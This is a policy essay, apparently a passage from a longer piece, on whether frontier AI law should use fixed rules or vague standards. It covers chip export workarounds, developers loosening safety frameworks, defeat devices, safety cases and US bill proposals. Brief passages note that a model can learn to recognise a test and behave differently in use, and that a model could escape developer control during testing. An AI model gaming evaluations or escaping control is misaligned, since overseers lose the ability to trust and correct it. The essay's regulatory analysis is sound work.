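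A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for export controls, rewrote the rule to remove the test for connection speed. A chip would need a licence if it exceeded either the existing performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", roughly the amount of computing power per unit of chip area. BIS said the density limit was meant to prevent future workarounds. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected it to cover the A800 and H800.

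Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to export that one too. But in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The case shows that a capable company can quickly design around a number, and that the government may need a year to respond. Officials were able to respond because they could read the specifications, see which measure Nvidia had lowered and replace it. If the law had instead banned exports that posed "an unreasonable risk to national security", Nvidia would have had no figure to design to. But it might have sold much the same chips on its own reading of "unreasonable", and officials would have had to argue about each one.

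### Taking advantage of "reasonable"

When companies evade a fixed threshold by staying just under it, the data can show a spike there. Exploiting a vague duty leaves no such spike, so a count of known cases will make rules look worse than they are. Experiments can partly correct for this bias.

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) tested whether people take advantage of an ambiguous signal. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, and lost money for every second they took. The instructions told them to wait for green, but nobody would punish them if they didn't. When the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, 58 per cent waited for green. When it turned yellow after nine seconds, only 39 per cent did. The share who moved on red did not change, so the additional rule-breaking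 came from people who would otherwise have obeyed.

Other people's behaviour mattered about as much as the yellow light. With no yellow light, watching somebody else go at nine seconds also cut compliance to 39 per cent, while watching somebody wait for green raised it only slightly, to 64 per cent. Adding the yellow light to the bad example did not reduce compliance further, which suggests that one excuse is enough for many people.

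Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared rules with standards. The two had similar effects when participants knew nothing about how other people behaved, but different effects when they did. Learning that others were disobeying influenced participants much more than learning that others were complying. A second study found a similar relationship between self-interest and legal ambiguity. Frontier developers watch each other closely and have a great deal of money at stake, so the choice between rules and standards probably makes a difference in AI law.

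These experiments are better evidence of how people treat a vague duty that nobody enforces than of how companies would treat a vague AI duty. They don't show that companies would be careless. Molleman and colleagues' participants were individuals with about £1 at stake and no fear of punishment, and a yellow light is a small ambiguity in an otherwise precise instruction. If penalties are heavy, a company unsure where the line is may take too much care, as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts.

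A company under a duty to be "reasonably safe" can also choose a benchmark that is easy to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West object to proposals to judge AI by whether it does better than the average human. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than humans do, and that engineers have always judged safety-critical systems by the harm their failures cause. A developer could adopt the human comparison in good faith and still face a much easier test than one based on harm.

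### What developers promise when they write the terms

The companies' own safety frameworks show how developers write when nobody requires them to be precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

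Some of the vagueness is avoidable, since a company that adopted the best commitment its peers had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance (20 against 75 per cent), where companies could copy a risk committee or an internal audit from any large bank. It was narrowest for risk analysis (17 against 39 per cent), where the methods may not exist yet. A low score doesn't prove that a company is unsafe, because the researchers assessed documents, not practice, and compared a young industry with much older ones.

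Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" qualified many important promises, including promises to pause. A company can easily comply on paper with commitments worded this way. Anthropic, for example, committed to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed every step without asking whether the result was safe.

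Several frameworks tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Stelling and colleagues report the worry that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others grounds to do the same.

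For a single company, the argument is often correct. A filter on one model achieves little if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also pointed out that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind less careful rivals.

However, a reasonable-practicability duty would accept the same argument. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard removed $40 million of expected harm, so a developer had to install it at a disproportion factor of 3. If four-fifths of that benefit disappears because attackers would move to a rival's unprotected model, the safeguard would remove only $8 million of expected harm, and the developer could refuse it. The rival could refuse for the same reason. But if both installed it, they would remove $80 million of expected harm for $100 million, and the same factor would require both to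 install it. A court could therefore apply the British test correctly and still excuse every developer. A legislature could prevent this by telling each developer to assume that its rivals will take the same precaution.

### Moving the line instead of evading it

A company that sets its own threshold can change it instead of evading it. This table shows four revisions that Stelling and colleagues describe or mention.

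| Company | Revision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From the December 2023 trial version to the April 2025 version | Dropped a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk |
| xAI | February to August 2025 | Replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that it "may" show outside testers unredacted documents; changed other promises from "would" to "may" |
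| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 (February 2025) to version 3.0 (September 2025) | Removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; allowed comparisons with competitors to justify a release |
| Anthropic | Version 3 (February 2026) | Removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally |

Google DeepMind turned something close to a rule into a standard, which left it more room to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The earlier threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the later one referred only to acceleration "from historical rates".

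Some of these revisions may have been sensible. A company can discover that a threshold was badly drawn, and it can loosen a public document without loosening its internal practices. Anthropic published a long explanation of its decision. xAI and Google DeepMind did not justify theirs clearly, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they were fixing a mistake or weakening their commitments.

xAI's changes also came before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies were therefore already softening their promises when the state could not fine them for breaking them. The law's fines now give them another reason to do so, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

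The revisions suggest that developers value room for interpretation more than they fear uncertainty, at least when they expect to do the interpreting. This evidence doesn't show that companies evade rules more often than they exploit standards, and no study has compared the two for AI developers. But outsiders found the under-reported French employees, the heavier Japanese cars and the redesigned chips because each law contained a number they could check. A developer that adopts an interpretation of "reasonable" that favors it may never be checked in this way. A standard is therefore riskier than a rule when few officials are equipped to supervise the duty.

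### Making evasion harder

The simplest remedy is the safety margin that the Berkeley researchers recommend. It works against a developer that stops short of the line, but much less well against one that distorts the measurement. When cars use 50 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, a government that wants real consumption of 6 litres per 100 kilometres has to set the limit at 4. No workable margin would have covered Volkswagen's discrepancy, which was a factor of 40. A tighter limit also makes gaming more valuable. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, regulation roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming the test while its competitors stayed honest.

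Using several measures makes a law harder to evade if exceeding any one of them is enough to trigger it. If a law applies only when two limits are both exceeded, a company can escape it by lowering whichever figure is easier to lower, as Nvidia did under the 2022 controls. The FRONTIER Act has the same flaw in its upper tiers, where a developer must exceed both a revenue figure and a spending figure. The 2023 chip rule instead applies when either limit is exceeded. However, a law triggered by any one measure also catches more harmless models. If each of three independent measures wrongly catches 5 per cent of them, the law will catch about 14 per cent.

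A fixed line is also harder to evade if the company doesn't know all the tests in advance. Volkswagen's engineers could program a car to recognise the official test because its details were fixed and public, but they could not prepare for every road in America. A regulator could likewise publish the capability it is testing for and the threshold score, but keep some of the questions secret and test the model again after release.

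Legislators can add a general duty to a fixed threshold, so that a developer just below it still has to justify leaving out a cheap safeguard. The chip rule does a limited version of this by requiring exporters to notify the government before they ship certain chips that fall just short of the limits. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this "grey zone" covers chips that stay under the density limit but "contravene the original intention of the rule", and the government may restrict them later. Officials therefore have to judge only the chips near the limits, and exporters of other chips can rely on the numbers.

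An AI law could require developers to notify the regulator of any model that scores within, say, ten points of a capability threshold. Some companies might then aim to score eleven points below it. But few would give up much to avoid sending a notice, since companies limit a model's score only when the duties it would trigger cost more than the profit they would lose by limiting it.

An anti-avoidance clause is hard to write well. A ban on anything done "in order to avoid the threshold" would catch a developer that trained a smaller and safer model to escape the law's duties, which may be what the legislature wanted. The clause should cover only steps that change the measurement without reducing the danger. It would then catch a Japanese manufacturer that added weight to a car and a French firm that left an employee off a form. The A800 would be a harder case, because its slower connections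 did make it somewhat less useful for training large models.

The American ban on defeat devices avoids much of this difficulty by describing what the device does. It covers anything that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emissions controls. An AI equivalent could forbid developers from releasing a model if they know its safeguards are much weaker in use than under test. It should not require proof that somebody planned the difference, because a model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software deliberately.

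Someone also has to check for evasion. Volkswagen sold cars with the banned software for years before the EPA accused it in September 2015. A week later, the agency announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its ordinary checks.

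## What does it cost to decide each case, and does the decision come in time?

Frontier AI has so few developers that a government could afford to check whether each developer has met its duty for every major release, but doing so early enough is harder. A court that rules only after an accident may reach the right answer too late to help anyone.

### Few developers and fewer precedents

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, says there are roughly five frontier laboratories. If each made four major releases a year, a regulator would make 20 decisions a year. At the $11 million per review in the earlier invented example, reviews would cost $220 million a year, or $44 million per company. A company in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so reviews over the same period would add at most 1.3 per cent.

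A rule would still be about $10 million cheaper per release under Kaplow's cost formula, but a 0.1 percentage point rise in the chance of a $10 billion disaster would cancel that saving.

Having few companies also makes close supervision practical. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for giving officials wide discretion and the power to demand information. It accepts that such discretion is risky and should be allowed only where no other kind of regulation can work, but argues that frontier AI meets this condition.

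Delay could cost far more than the reviewers do. In the earlier example, holding a model back for three months cost its developer $2 billion in profit, or about $22 million a day. At that rate, a 60-day review would cost $1.3 billion in lost profit, more than 100 times the price of the review. A regulator with too few staff could therefore be very expensive even if its budget is small.

The small number of cases is a disadvantage for building precedent. Suppose that courts rule on a developer's precautions only after a disaster, and that each of the 20 models released every year has a 1 per cent chance of causing one. On average, the first disaster would come after five years. The trial would add further delay, and the judgment would concern a model that nobody used any more. If the developer settled, there would be no judgment. Smaller accidents would bring more cases, but developers would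 learn little about guarding against biological weapons from a ruling on bad medical advice.

A regulator that reviews every release would make 20 decisions in the first year. Regular assessments would also produce decisions quickly. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, or 15 assessments a year for five companies. Developers could learn from these decisions only if they could read the reasons, some of which would contain trade secrets or information useful to an attacker.

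### When the court arrives after the disaster

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares lawsuits after an accident with regulation before it. He identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Two of the four considerations give some support to lawsuits in AI. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which is some reason to let them choose their own precautions and pay for their mistakes. A system of lawsuits is also cheap to run, because most conduct harms no one and so never reaches a court. Shavell (2012) shows in a later model that this saving lets courts examine each case in more detail than a regulator would.

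The other two considerations favour regulation. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, so they may not sue its developer, and a developer that is sued may be unable to pay the damages.

An invented example shows how a company's inability to pay for a disaster weakens its incentive to prevent one. A company worth $20 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A $300 million safeguard would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $500 million. If the company were liable whether or not it was careless, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $100 million, because it can't lose more than $20 billion. Under a duty of reasonable care, installing the safeguard would free it from liability altogether, saving it an expected $200 million. The incentive is stronger, but the saving is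 still less than the safeguard's price, so the company leaves it out.

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, but this would help only up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover. No company or insurer could pay for the worst cases. At the $10 million per life used earlier, ten million deaths come to $100 trillion. Payment also wouldn't undo the harm. Shavell concludes that regulation should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health and the environment.

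Courts that judge after the event also have trouble ignoring what happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide presentation about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

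Some of the students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24 per cent of them chose to hire the operator. The rest acted as jurors after a flood. They heard almost the same evidence, and 57 per cent of them decided that the city should have hired the operator. The judge also warned about half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference.

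The experiment was small, and the jurors didn't deliberate together. Some of the difference may also not have been a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how likely it was beforehand. Suppose experts thought that a model's chance of causing a disaster was either 1 per cent or 10 per cent, and that the two figures were equally likely to be right. Their best estimate would be 5.5 per cent. If the disaster then happens, the odds are ten to one that the higher figure was right, and the best estimate rises to 9.2 per cent. A court can properly use 9.2 per cent when it considers what the next developer should do, but it should judge this developer by 5.5 per cent, because the developer had no way to know more.

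The prospect of being judged harshly in hindsight may make a rich company more careful, which some people would welcome. It has less effect on a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway.

People who decide before an accident may have the opposite bias. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. A regulator reviewing a model before release might make this mistake, especially after approving a dozen others that caused no trouble.

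### Review before the act: the North Sea

A standard does not have to wait for an accident. Britain's offshore oil industry has to satisfy one before it produces any oil.

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The Department of Energy both promoted oil production and inspected platforms for safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections superficial. He recommended moving inspections to HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, and replacing many detailed rules with broader goals that each operator would have to show it had met.

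Under regulations that followed in 1992, an operator may not run a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also set a limit for the refuge where workers shelter from fire and smoke. The chance that an accident would make the refuge unusable before people could escape had to be below one in 1,000 a year. The regime combined a standard with a fixed risk threshold, and officials applied both before production began.

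Operators also have to tell HSE about a new platform while they are designing it, when moving a refuge or a gas pipe is still cheap. They must revise the safety case when the platform changes substantially and review it thoroughly at least every five years. HSE charges operators for its work, so they bear most of the cost of deciding their cases.

British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters happened on average once every 25 years without safety cases (an invented rate), the chance of having none in the 34 years since 1992 would still be about one in four. The industry also improved its equipment and procedures for other reasons.

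A safety case can also fail by merely confirming what everyone already wanted to believe, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls "paper safety". In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies and their reviewers could easily assume that a model is safe because it resembles its predecessors.

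Time is the main obstacle to copying the offshore regime. The 1992 regulations required an operator to submit its safety case at least six months before starting production. That is a small delay for a platform that will operate for 25 years, but a developer may replace a model within a year. Reviewers could save time by learning about a model during training instead of starting from nothing when it is finished. Evaluators working inside the company could do this. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at each company, with much the same access as its employees, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

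Earlier review also deals with dangers that arise before release. A model can escape its developer's control during testing, or do damage while the developer uses it for internal research. A law that requires approval only for release would do nothing about either danger.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts much of that burden on the defendant. The prosecution must show that an employer exposed people to a real risk. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2002 that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer is the one who knows the facts.

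The earlier example of a $50 million safeguard shows how much this could matter for AI. The developer was excused from installing it only if the lowest of the three risk estimates was right. If nobody can show which estimate is right, the developer wins when the government has to prove that the safeguard was required, but loses under section 40 because it can't prove that the lowest estimate is correct.

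Section 40 applies only in court, usually after something has gone wrong. The offshore regime imposes a similar burden earlier, because an operator cannot run a platform until it has made a convincing case.

This burden could be too heavy for AI developers. If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a highly capable model, a developer that had to prove such a model safe could not release it, however beneficial it was. Section 40 is less demanding, because the employer only has to show that no further precaution was reasonably practicable.

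OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June 2026, would leave the decision to release a model with the developer. According to Khan, the federal evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline. A slow or understaffed evaluator would therefore have no effect on the release, so Congress would have less reason to pay for a good one.

### Three American answers

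The FRONTIER Act would divide the work between private assessors and the government. The largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors, who could see the developers' unredacted records at any time. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then suspend the model on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger was too urgent to wait. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

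Each developer chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. Licensing provides some protection, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on assessors' independence.

Senator Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would put more of the decision into rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write "measurable" requirements for models that could cause catastrophic harm. A developer could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that the model met these requirements. The government and outside experts would also test models continuously.

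In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide says officials with national security expertise might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside specialists might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell's framework contains no legislative text, and she had not decided how to enforce it. It may still become influential, since the Democrats' victory in November gives her a chance to chair the committee again.

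Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would leave the final decision to a judge. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm. The harm would have to be on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act (more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured) and have much the same causes.

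TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that evaluators would have to report such a risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Officials would then have to prepare a case, and no other federal agency could suspend the model in the meantime.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft because the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't mention the harm that leaving the model available could cause.

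The evaluators could certify themselves, which is weaker than what Anthropic wanted in June. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's earlier framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

The proposals differ most in what happens while the evidence is still unclear.

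| Regime | Who decides | What they decide | While the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety case | HSE | Whether the operator has shown that it has reduced the risks far enough | The platform stays shut |
| Cantwell framework | An independent auditor | Whether the model meets federal requirements | The developer can't release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, advised by a licensed assessor | Whether catastrophic risk is imminent | The model stays available unless the secretary makes a preliminary finding |
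| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Whether a sufficiently large risk is foreseeable and imminent | The model stays available |

Requiring an independent judge's approval makes it harder for a government to use the power to block models to punish a company it dislikes. ARI, which wants strict regulation, also proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the government go through the courts to halt a model, though only if the proposal's other layers of oversight have failed.

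Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared the draft bill to emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that those dangers are ordinary, while some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. He would have the model taken down first and then let the company challenge the decision quickly in court.

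The invented figures give a rough idea of when he would be right. If suspending a model costs $22 million a day and the disaster would cost $10 billion, suspending it first is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.2 per cent a day. For a $1 trillion disaster, that threshold falls to about one in 45,000 a day. The calculation leaves out what users lose while the model is unavailable, which could be a great deal if hospitals or power companies depend on it.

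The word "imminent" is a problem in both bills. A biological weapon can take years to develop, so the danger might not look imminent until a terrorist group had nearly finished one, long after the group had got what it needed from the model. If the developer had published the weights, a suspension would not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

Stanciuc reported on 20 October that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws. Cimino also said that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government never used the power, and that it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold. But he promised new wording only on state law.

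On 7 December Amodei acknowledged that the clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the document as a complete bill. He said the company would support federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further, along with a power to hold back models on safety grounds. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), describes these concessions but mentions no revised draft.

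### What a threshold leaves to argue about

Each decision-maker would need different knowledge. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act would have to estimate a model's economic benefits and its chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and few organisations could do both well. A judge under Anthropic's draft would have to predict a disaster from conflicting expert evidence. An auditor under Cantwell's framework would have an easier job because NIST would already have decided what counted as safe enough.

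Adding a number does not always make the decision easier. The figures of $1 billion and 50 people in Anthropic's draft don't work as a fixed threshold, because no test can show whether a model would kill 49 people or 51. The parties would mostly argue about how likely the disaster was and how soon it might happen, and the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" don't specify how likely or how soon it has to be.

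A limit on training compute would end most of these arguments, but a limit on the probability of harm would leave nearly all of them unresolved because somebody would still have to estimate that probability.

A capability threshold falls in between. The auditor only has to decide whether the model scored above, say, 50 per cent on a named test, not whether it is safe. The developer can still object that the evaluator used the wrong tools or allowed too many attempts, either of which can change the result. If NIST fixed the number of attempts in advance, companies would argue about that number once, during drafting, instead of at every release.

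Disputes about measurement are usually cheaper to settle than disputes about safety, because either side can ask for the test to be repeated. Repeating an automated test might take a day, but a laboratory study with human volunteers could take months, and by then the developer might have a newer model waiting for review.
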